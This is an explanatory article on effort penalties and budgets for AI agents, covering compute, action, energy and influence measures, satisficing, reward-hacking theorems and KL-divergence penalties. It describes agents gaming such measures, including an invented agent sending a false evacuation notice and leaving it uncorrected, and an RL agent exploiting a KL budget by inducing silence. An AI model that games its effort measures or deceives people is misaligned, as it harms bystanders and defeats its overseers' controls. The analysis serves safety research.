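# Gameable measures of effort in AI systems: compute, action count, energy and influence

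## Effort penalties and the four quantities they could charge for

An effort penalty subtracts from an AI agent's objective an amount proportional to how much the agent does or uses. An AI agent here is a program that chooses its own steps toward a goal, such as a language model that can run searches, execute commands and send messages. Proponents hope that a penalized agent will do its task and little else. An effort budget serves the same purpose but sets a fixed cap instead. Both need an effort measure, which is the quantity to be counted. The four recurring candidates are the computing the agent uses, the number of actions it takes, the energy it consumes, and its influence on the world.

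Effort penalties borrow from human laziness. Henage (2022), in *Laziness in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that people rarely spend their lives gathering money, contacts and power at full capacity, and attributed this to motivation rather than a lack of intelligence. Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who complains that "work costs nothing to an LLM" (a large language model), so models left unchecked make systems larger rather than better. The safety argument for penalizing an agent's effort has higher stakes than bloated code, and its standard example is a car that needs painting.

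### Why a small goal can absorb unlimited effort

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asked how to build an advanced AI that can paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach into pink-painted cars. *Mild optimization*, another article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, reduces the task to one car. The agent tries to maximize the average value of its utility function, a numerical score that is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car does not raise the score.

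The agent can never be certain of the result. It maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it ranks a plan with probability 0.9999 above one with probability 0.999. A second coat of paint, a spare car or a guard on the garage might each raise the probability a little. Arbital states the condition in terms of ergs (an erg is one ten-millionth of a joule of energy). If, for every prospect the agent can bring about, there is a better one that takes one more erg, then no plan that leaves an erg unused can be the best, and the agent uses up all the energy there is.

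*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) makes the same point with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, whose job is to fill one cauldron. If the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to become more certain, perhaps in case the cauldron leaks. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent that must make exactly ten paperclips and always finds checking the count again more valuable than stopping.

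All of these examples assume that more effort always raises the probability of success a little, but some effort would lower it. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) pointed out that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition and might fail, which would be a reason to stay modest. Still, the argument only needs some kind of extra effort to help, and one more check on the paint is usually available. A more serious limit is that the argument describes an ideal maximizer and doesn't show that a present-day language model ranks plans by tiny differences in their probability of success.

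### Why a satisfiable goal is not enough

The pink-car goal already has a ceiling, so adding one can't solve the problem. The next option is to put a threshold on the expectation itself, so that the agent accepts any plan that gives at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car. This is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for behaviour organized around an acceptable level rather than the best outcome. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that Simon did not mean merely a way to approximate optimizing with less effort. The distinction matters here because an acceptable level describes the outcome, not how much effort the agent uses to reach it. In that paper's learning model, exploration fails to settle when the acceptable level is too high.

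A threshold permits both modest and extreme plans. As Arbital notes, a probability of 0.99999999 is also above 0.95. Which plan the agent picks then depends on which it happens to consider first. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent confidence. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement.

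Armstrong adds that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn into a maximizer, because a maximizer will do at least as well at reaching the level. A commenter gave the example of Sally, who has a target of 9 expected paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she can meet her target only by rewriting herself. Other commenters replied that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, and much of the thread turns on which definition of satisficing people had in mind. Under any of those definitions, a threshold removes some of the pressure toward extreme plans but adds no pressure against them, which a charge for effort is meant to do.

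### Mild optimization and low impact

People want the painter to optimize mildly, which means pursuing a goal to a sufficient degree and then stopping, without searching for extreme solutions. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that puts in enough effort to achieve its goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever but not maximally clever. Satisficing is different because it concerns which results are good enough, however hard the agent worked for them.

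Arbital's *Low impact* defines a low-impact agent as one that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Such an agent can still optimize very hard. It may paint one car and then search through strange plans for a way to reduce its side effects at the twentieth decimal place. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system under a side-effect penalty that uses every resource it has, as discreetly as possible, to keep bystanders from noticing it at work. Arbital argues that a designer should want both low impact and mild optimization, partly because a mild optimizer puts less strain on a subtly flawed impact measure (a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world).

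Mildness is hard to build in directly because there is no good way to measure it. Taylor and colleagues write that it is unclear how to regularize a system against "optimizing too hard" without a clear way to measure optimization. Engineers do have rough substitutes for such a measure. They limit the search depth of computer chess players to make games enjoyable, and they stop training runs early to prevent overfitting. Tokens, tool calls and joules are similar substitutes, and they are attractive because a machine can count them.

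### The penalty and the budget

The penalty can be written as

$$J(\pi) = V(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is a plan or way of behaving, $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of the task under that plan, $C(\pi)$ is the measured effort in some unit, and $\lambda$ is the price per unit, stated in the same currency as $V$. The agent picks the plan with the highest $J$. In words: task value minus price times measured effort. The budget version drops the price and adds a cap $B$:

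$$\text{maximize } V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le B$$

A made-up example shows how an effort penalty changes the pink-car argument. Suppose a pink car is worth 1 and each unit of effort cuts the chance of failure tenfold. One unit gives a success probability of 0.9, two give 0.99, three give 0.999 and four give 0.9999. Without a penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit, it stops after three, because the third unit adds 0.009 and the fourth would add only 0.0009. The penalty has to be roughly the right size, though. If it is above 0.9 per unit, the agent doesn't start at all, and if it is very small, the agent continues for many more units.

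A cap of three units would produce the same paint job, but the agent would use its whole allowance if each unit still helped, whereas a penalty on each unit gives it a reason to economize throughout. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a summary of suggestions by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, describes an intermediate option in which every bit-flip in the system carries a utility penalty that starts very small and rises steeply as processing increases. Henage proposes another hybrid, in which half of the agent's utility at any given time would depend on not doing work above some threshold in the next hour. An agent that stayed within the threshold would secure 50 percent of its utility after one hour, 75 percent after two and 87.5 percent after three.

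Effort budgets are related to an older idea, bounded optimality, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) traces back to the mid-1980s. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its hardware can run in a given environment. Research on bounded optimality takes the machine's limits as given and studies how to do well within them, whereas an effort budget limits a machine that could do more.

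*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* also proposes a safeguard that needs no effort measure. A system would raise an exception when events with a probability below 0.0001 percent still affect its plan. In the example above, a probability floor at that level would end the pursuit at about six units. This limits how far an agent pursues certainty, but it would not stop the agent from choosing an enormous plan that reduces the chance of failure to the floor in a single step.

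An agent with an effort penalty is still a maximizer, but of $J$ instead of $V$, so it gains as much from finding an error in $C$ as from saving real effort. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimization a proxy can become negatively correlated with what the developer intended, and that nobody can locate in advance the point where this happens. It therefore argues for a principled limit on optimization in general-purpose AI. The same reasoning applies to that limit if its measure is itself a proxy.

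### Four quantities and three tests

Henage did not give a unit for "work". In the comments, Jon Garcia suggested using either the joules needed to reach each candidate goal or the computation needed to plan for it, which could also be stated in joules. The other two quantities an effort penalty could penalize are the number of actions and influence itself.

| Quantity | Units | What it would count in the pink-car task |
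|---|---|---|
| Compute | operations, tokens, running time | planning the job and checking the result |
| Action count | steps, tool calls, messages | each command, order or request |
| Energy | joules | electricity for the processors and, if the meter covers it, the spray gun |
| Influence | no agreed unit | the difference between the world with the agent's activity and the world without it |

An operation is one elementary calculation by a processor. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one, and is a common stand-in for compute. Different measures of compute can give different results, because a large model performs more operations per token than a small one, and the same operations take less time on a faster chip. A tool call is one request by a language-model agent to an outside program, and it may contain a single search or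 a script with a thousand commands. Energy has a well-defined unit, but someone has to decide whether to count only the energy used by the chip or to include the building or the machinery that the agent directs.

Influence has to be measured against a stated baseline, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. Proposals for scoring it use different kinds of measure. One, which *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* takes from Kulveit, would penalize the mutual information between the AI and distant parts of its environment, meaning how much the state of one reveals about the state of the other.

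Compute, actions and energy are things the agent puts in. Influence is what comes out, and it is the thing a designer actually wants to keep small. Whether any of the four can do the job depends on three tests:

- Can anyone measure the quantity reliably? Two people who examine the same run should get the same number, and the agent should have no way to alter it.
- Can the agent shift the cost onto something uncharged? If it emails a body shop, the shop does the spraying and pays for the electricity. This is displaced work.
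- Does a low score imply a small effect? A short command can repaint a car or wipe the garage's records, at about the same price.

Garcia's example assumes that energy passes the test on effects. An AI that values smiles could say friendly words to everybody or wire up everyone's facial muscles. The example works because the terrible plan also takes far more energy, so a lazy AI would prefer the words. Influence, unlike energy, would pass the test on effects by definition if it were measured correctly. But it has no agreed unit, so it has not yet passed the test on measurement.

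### The claim that robust laziness is hard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the whole approach will fail for very capable systems. They mix different types of reasons in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of their book's online supplement on the If Anyone Builds It website.

They argue that companies won't build a lazy AI because it would be less profitable, and that nobody knows how to instil any disposition robustly with modern methods anyway. They grant that a large international project could create practice problems that penalize an AI for doing too much, which amounts to an effort penalty applied in training. They predict that this would produce "something like a surface patch", because planning that pushes the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little and refrains from building anything that pushes harder. Yudkowsky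 thinks ordinary training encourages effort. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* he points to o1, an OpenAI model whose training reinforced chains of thought that reached correct answers, and so taught it to notice errors, backtrack and look for other approaches.

Google DeepMind, itself a developer, gives the commercial point some support. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it does not expect satisficing and similar limits on the amount of optimization to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. It is more favorable to something close to a budget, in which agents carry out well-scoped tasks with a clearly limited set of resources, and thinks this arguably sacrifices little value. The prediction about a surface patch is harder to assess, because Yudkowsky and Soares base it on a lesson they draw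 from past research and describe no experiment that tests it.

These objections would apply even with a perfect effort measure, and refuting them would not provide one. Two of their other remarks do bear on what to measure. The first is that a lazy agent might build a harder-working one to do its job, which is displaced work on a large scale. The second is that as an agent becomes smarter and better resourced, it can get much more done with the same effort. If so, a penalty that limits a weak agent to small effects may not limit a strong one, even if effort is measured accurately and the agent delegates none of the work.

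## The argument that charging for inputs favours powerful single actions

Even an agent with limited capabilities can get a large effect from little effort if it has access to an action that does a lot at once. An effort penalty gives it a reason to use that action. The following example is invented.

### Freeing the hall

Forty traders have tables in a public hall, and an agent has to clear the hall by Friday. Completing the task is worth 10. Under plan A, the agent sends each trader a polite request to move. Under plan B, it sends one false evacuation notice to everyone in the building. Suppose for now that both plans are certain to work.

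Without a penalty, both plans score 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a penalty of 0.1 per action, A loses 4 points and scores 6, while B loses 0.1 and scores 9.9. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 reduces A's score to 2 and B's only to 9.8. Above 0.25, A scores less than zero, the score for doing nothing, so between 0.25 and 10 only B is worth carrying out. A cap of ten actions also rules out A but allows B. A penalty above 10 stops both plans, along with every harmless one-action plan.

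| | Plan A: 40 polite requests | Plan B: one false evacuation notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 6,000 | 150 |
| Actions | 40 | 1 |
| Energy | about 1,300 joules | about 33 joules |
| Score at 0.1 per action | 6 | 9.9 |
| Score at 0.2 per action | 2 | 9.8 |
| Fits a cap of ten actions | no | yes |
| Who feels it | 40 people, who can each say no | everyone in the building |

The token counts assume 150 tokens per message. The energy figures use an estimate from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) of about 0.22 joules per token written by Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Other estimates are much higher. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including idle machines and data-centre overhead. If each message used that much energy, A would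 use about 35,000 joules and B 864. The choice of figure changes the totals by a factor of 26, but A still uses forty times as much energy as B.

The table covers only the inputs used to carry out each plan. Finding plan B also takes compute, and a long enough search could cancel the saving.

A higher penalty per action also makes the agent more willing to choose the notice when it might fail. Suppose the requests are certain to work and the notice works with probability $p$. With no penalty, the agent would choose the notice only if it were also certain to work. With a penalty of 0.1 per action, it prefers the notice whenever $p$ is above 0.61, and with a penalty of 0.2, whenever $p$ is above 0.22. A designer who responds to bad behaviour by raising the penalty would therefore make the notice more attractive relative to the requests, until the penalty is high enough that the agent does nothing.

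### Why the cheapest plan has the most leverage

The example follows from the penalty formula, $J(\pi) = V(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi)$, where $C$ is the measured input. All plans that fully achieve the task have the same $V$, so the one with the lowest $C$ has the highest $J$. Leverage is an action's effect divided by its measured input. If the effect is the task itself, the successful plan with the lowest $C$ has the most leverage by definition. Plan A frees one fortieth of a hall per action, and plan B frees a whole hall per action.

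Side effects enter only when someone writes down what the designer really wants:

$$W(\pi) = V(\pi) - H(\pi)$$

Here $H$ is the harm a plan does besides achieving the task. Suppose the requests do no harm and the panic does a harm of 50. Then A is worth 10 to the designer and B is worth −40. But $J$ does not include $H$, so the agent would choose B whether the harm was 50 or 5,000.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes this indifference in agents with no effort penalty. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A penalty for each step would give the robot another reason to hit the vase, since going around it takes extra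 steps.

Plans that use few inputs may often be harmful for a practical reason, although the formula doesn't require them to be. A single action can replace forty only if it uses something that already reaches many people or machines, such as an alarm, an administrator's account or a mailing list, and these rarely affect only the intended targets. The agent empties the whole building with an evacuation notice because moving only the forty traders would take more inputs.

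Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a stronger result for a world with limited resources. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still give up a little of it to gain more of something that earns reward. In one of their examples, a recommendation system's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimizes only the first two, total value rises for a while and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair.

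Under an effort penalty, the objective includes the finished task and the saved effort but omits the traders' goodwill. The theorem assumes that giving up some of one attribute always allows more of another, and that the robot raises its objective as high as possible. The hall example meets the first condition only when upsetting people saves effort, as it does with the notice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their results as support for penalizing an agent's impact, which means penalizing effects instead of inputs.

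### When cheap plans are harmless

One reply is that most plans with a low penalty do no damage. Instead of posting the notice, the agent could send one message to the manager of the hall, who might move all forty traders to another room. If the message is certain to work, this plan also scores 9.9, with a penalty of 0.1. The reply is probably right for easy tasks, because they can usually be done in a short, harmless way, and the penalty then discourages anything more elaborate, as its proponents hope.

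It stops being right when the harmless plan is slightly less reliable. If the manager agrees nine times out of ten, the message scores 8.9 and the notice scores higher again. Even when the two plans tie, the penalty does not favour the message, and a penalty on tokens would favour whichever text is shorter.

Counting the harmless plans that use few inputs can also be misleading. Out of a thousand one-message plans, perhaps 990 are harmless, but nearly all of those would leave the traders where they are. The relevant figure is the harmless share of the plans that would free the hall, and that share is likely to shrink as tasks get harder.

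How the agent chooses a plan also matters. An agent that draws plans at random from what people normally do, and accepts one if it works and takes little effort, will rarely come across the notice, whereas an agent that ranks every plan it can think of will choose the notice even if it is one plan in a million. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design between these two, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best options, such as the top 1 percent. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, contrasts the quantilizer with a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. An effort penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent the crash, because sending a few large orders takes little effort.

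Limiting how hard an agent tries doesn't rule out extreme solutions either. According to Arbital, an agent that optimizes only mildly might still come across a solution that is easy to find and turns the galaxies into pink-painted cars.

### When the agent would do nothing

Doing nothing incurs a smaller penalty than any plan, so a penalized agent stays idle whenever no plan is worth its penalty. This might make it seem safe by default. The agent also has no reason to keep acting once the hall is free, which was the purpose of the penalty in the pink-car problem.

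While the task is unfinished, doing nothing scores zero, so the agent will do nothing only if every plan scores below zero. Ruling out the notice takes a penalty above 10 per action, which also rules out the message to the manager. No penalty per action can rule out one without the other, because each takes one action and achieves the same thing.

Inaction can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. An effort penalty can similarly discourage an agent from repairing harm after it finishes its task. Suppose the agent has sent its false notice and the hall is empty. A second message telling everyone there was no emergency would reduce the harm, but it would incur the same 0.1 penalty as the false notice. Sending it would lower the score from 9.9 to 9.8 without adding to the value of the task, so the agent leaves the notice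 uncorrected.

### Goodhart's law and unhackable proxies

Plan B is an example of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. In an agent's ordinary runs, more messages may well go with larger effects. But once the agent scores higher for sending fewer messages, it searches for plans that have large effects with few messages.

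*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional case, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when someone drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal case, optimization pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation held. The notice fits the extremal case best, because a record of polite requests could show a close link between messages and effects without containing anything like a false alarm.

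Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer could improve a proxy in any way at all without ever making the true objective worse. Their definition compares policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy $J$ and a true objective $W$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

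$$W(\pi) < W(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if there is a pair of policies for which it ranks the worse one higher, and unhackable if no such pair exists. With harm of 50, plans B and A are such a pair at every positive price up to 10, and at higher prices too.

Some imperfect proxies pass the test in simple settings. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true value. If only the attic earns a reward, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

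These examples allow only eight combinations of rooms. If the agent can also randomize, no useful proxy is unhackable. Suppose the proxy and the true objective agree on the best and worst policies, but a third policy lies 30 percent of the way from worst to best on the proxy and 60 percent of the way on the true objective. A mixed policy that follows the best policy with probability 45 percent and the worst otherwise lies at 45 percent on both scales. It beats the third policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true objective. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy sits at the same point on both scales, in which case the two objectives rank all policies identically.

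That argument covers agents that can flip a coin once and stick with the result. Skalse and colleagues also proved the result for policies that depend only on the current situation. On the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two is constant. The same holds if the set is limited to policies that are close to the best, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness. For any finite list of policies that differ in their behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true objective's, but a designer would have to find it.

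The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current ones. A charge per action meets these assumptions. Adding it to the task reward produces another proxy, which will be hackable however large the charge is, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the designer does. The theorem also covers a cap, because a task with a cap is still a finite environment in which the agent can randomize.

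This objection to effort penalties is weaker than it may seem. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Nearly every measure fails this test, including tokens, tool calls and joules, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also note that the definition counts harmless reversals. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes would score badly if it solved climate change instead. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement that no pair be reversed clearly too restrictive and proposes a different definition of reward hacking. It also finds that in many realistic cases a proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

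### Charging for unusual behaviour

Another possible effort measure is how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour. Developers of language models already use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns to produce text that scores well with a reward model, a second program that predicts people's ratings. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $P$ and the original one $Q$:

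$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This measure takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each thing the new policy might do has become, then averages the results, giving more weight to what the new policy does often. If the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat.

In the hall example, this measure would correctly favour the forty requests over the false notice. Suppose the original model sends the requests in one run out of ten and the notice in one run out of 100,000. A policy that always sends the requests then diverges from the original model by 2.3 nats, and one that always sends the notice diverges by 11.5. If both plans earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty raises their probabilities by the same factor, so the requests remain 10,000 times as likely as the notice. A penalty per action would instead favour the notice.

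The protection a KL penalty gives depends on how the reward goes wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward $U$ into true utility $V$ and an error $X$, so that $U = V + X$. They studied the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They proved that if the reward under the original policy is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

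The proof moves a small amount of probability very far out. Choose a threshold $t$ and give rewards above it a total probability of $c/t$. The average rises by at least about $c$, because something worth more than $t$ now happens a fraction $c/t$ of the time. The KL cost is at most

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{\Pr_Q(U > t)}$$

and this shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. To put numbers on it, suppose the original policy exceeds any reward $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and set $c$ to 10. With $t$ at 1,000, the cost is at most 0.21 nats. With $t$ at one million, it is at most 0.0004 nats, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. A policy like this behaves normally in all but one run in 100,000, and in that run it does something that the reward model scores absurdly high. If true utility has a light tail, its average ends up no better than under the original policy.

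The same paper shows that the penalty works when the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility. If true utility has no upper bound, it then grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. The tails matter in a similar way without KL divergence, when considering only outcomes whose measured reward passes a high threshold. This could describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings no gain in true utility.

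Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and gain only a few hundredths of a point in reward. This suggests that the catastrophe wasn't a practical concern for those two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The guarantee doesn't clearly apply to them either, because the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of true utility. In follow-up experiments, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) deliberately made the measured reward heavy-tailed.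 Under a KL penalty, the true reward first rose with the measured one and then fell. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a generalization of KL divergence, gave a steadier relationship between the two.

### Buying a lasting change with one payment

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested a KL budget. Their agent played a teacher in a simulated conversation, and Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget limited the agent's departure from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

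With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence gave a decent reward. Starting the silence used many nats because Mixtral rarely goes silent, but after a few empty lines Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget on the same switch and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5, as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent.

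This is plan B under a different measure. The agent incurs the divergence once, at the start, and the effect lasts. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had fallen. They advise developers to look at total divergence instead of divergence per token.

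They had first tried a fixed penalty per token and could not find a good setting. The agent ignored a low penalty as soon as it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and when the penalty was high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned to do anything useful. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in four small grid-world games. It penalized distance from a safe policy, measured by how often each policy visits each state, and checked whether any penalty size would make a policy trained on the true reward score higher than both the safe policy and one that exploits the flawed reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty size did so in any of ten training runs. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable size existed in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the type of policy and the distance formula.

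The Mixtral experiment also shows that a measure of departure from ordinary behaviour depends on the model used to define what is ordinary. Ten nats is enough to make an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, so the model probably makes silence look more normal than it is. According to their theory, this can happen because a careful imitator in a new situation can't rule out simple behaviours it has never seen. An agent that seeks reward can exploit that uncertainty. The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run, so it doesn't predict how large the problem will be in a real model. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows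 how to build a practical version.

### What the theorems leave open about tokens, tool calls and joules

The results on heavy tails are about errors in the reward, and an effort penalty can be put in the same terms. The measured reward is $J$, the true utility is $W$, and the error is the difference between them:

$$X = J - W = H - \lambda C$$

The error is large when a plan does a lot of harm at little measured cost, as the evacuation notice does. $W$ can then fall a long way while $J$ stays near its maximum of 10, the value of freeing the hall. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about runaway rewards doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the measured reward can become extremely high. Their reassuring result doesn't apply either, because it requires the error to be independent of true utility, and harm is part of both.

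Capping the reward has a drawback when an agent's objective is open-ended. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit, which is known to have heavy tails. With a cap, their theorem would not apply, but the agent would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the general case of a measure that differs from the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too much is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the discrepancy and the goal are not independent, which is the case that applies to the hall.

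Applying either result to a particular effort measure requires knowing how harm per token, per tool call or per joule is distributed across the plans an agent can reach, including the very rare ones. None of these theorems gives that distribution, and ordinary logs may not reveal it. If one run in 100,000 contains an action like the evacuation notice, a sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 1 percent chance of including one. The other 99 percent of samples could show effects rising steadily with token count.

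## The argument over charging for thought: search costs and delegation

An agent has to find a plan before carrying it out. In the hall example, the false evacuation notice saved 5,850 tokens compared with the forty polite requests, but that count left out the thinking behind each plan. If the agent needs 6,000 more tokens of thinking to find the notice, the notice uses more tokens in total, and a charge on all tokens favors the requests. This is the best reason to prefer compute to the other effort measures. Extreme plans are often unusual, unusual plans tend to take longer to find, and a charge on thinking makes the agent stop looking sooner.

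*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) developed this argument. An embedded agent thinks inside the world it acts on, for example on a chip. Its designer can therefore write an objective that penalizes thinking, just as it could penalize anything else that happens in the world. Every search is then penalized, including the search for a plan that needs little thought. Kinniment compares this to people and animals, for whom thinking also takes effort. People settle for acceptable options when they have many to compare, and in experiments they trade mental effort against physical pain.

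### The ticket machine

Kinniment illustrates the argument with a kind of slot machine. For a fixed price, the machine prints a ticket with a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many tickets as she likes but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number.

Suppose her best ticket so far is $m$ and each ticket costs $c$. Another ticket helps only if it beats $m$, so its expected gain is

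$$\int_m^1 (x - m)\,dx = \frac{(1-m)^2}{2}$$

In words, the chance of beating $m$ is $1-m$, and a ticket that beats it does so by $(1-m)/2$ on average. The player should stop once this gain is no larger than the price:

$$\frac{(1-m)^2}{2} \le c \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad m \ge 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

She only has to look one ticket ahead. Her best ticket never gets worse, so if the next one isn't worth its price, no later one will be. In the chapter *Applications. Markov Models*, the statistician Thomas Ferguson derives the same threshold for deciding when to accept an offer for a house. The rule stays the same even if the seller can't go back to an earlier offer.

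Each new ticket reaches the threshold with probability $\sqrt{2c}$, so the player buys $1/\sqrt{2c}$ tickets on average.

| Price per ticket | Stops at | Average number of tickets | Average value of the ticket she keeps | Chance that it is in the top thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 10% |

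She shouldn't play if a ticket costs more than 0.5. If tickets are free, she has no reason to stop before she gets a perfect one.

For an agent, the tickets are plans, the number on a ticket is how well the plan does the task, and the price is the compute needed to evaluate it. The agent still maximizes its total score, but the compute it uses to search counts against that score, so it behaves like a satisficer when choosing a plan. Kinniment suggests that this could make its mildness more stable than a real satisficer's, because the agent is already a maximizer and has no reason to rewrite itself as one.

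The last column of the table shows what the price could achieve. Suppose the extreme plans are the best-scoring thousandth of all plans. With free search, the agent always picks one of them. At a price of 0.02, it picks one once in 200 tries, because it effectively chooses at random from the best-scoring 20 percent, much as a quantilizer would.

### Which plans the agent examines first

The table assumes that plans come up in random order and that there is only one kind of ticket. A real agent may find an extreme plan first, as Taylor and colleagues showed with their paperclip maker.

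An agent penalized for thinking may even have a reason to examine extreme plans first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies a searcher who pays to open boxes with different costs and odds, and keeps only the best prize. In its example, a research department can develop one or both of two technologies, but will use only one. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and an 80 percent chance of saving nothing. Alpha is much better on average, but the department does slightly better by starting with omega, because it can stop searching if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails.

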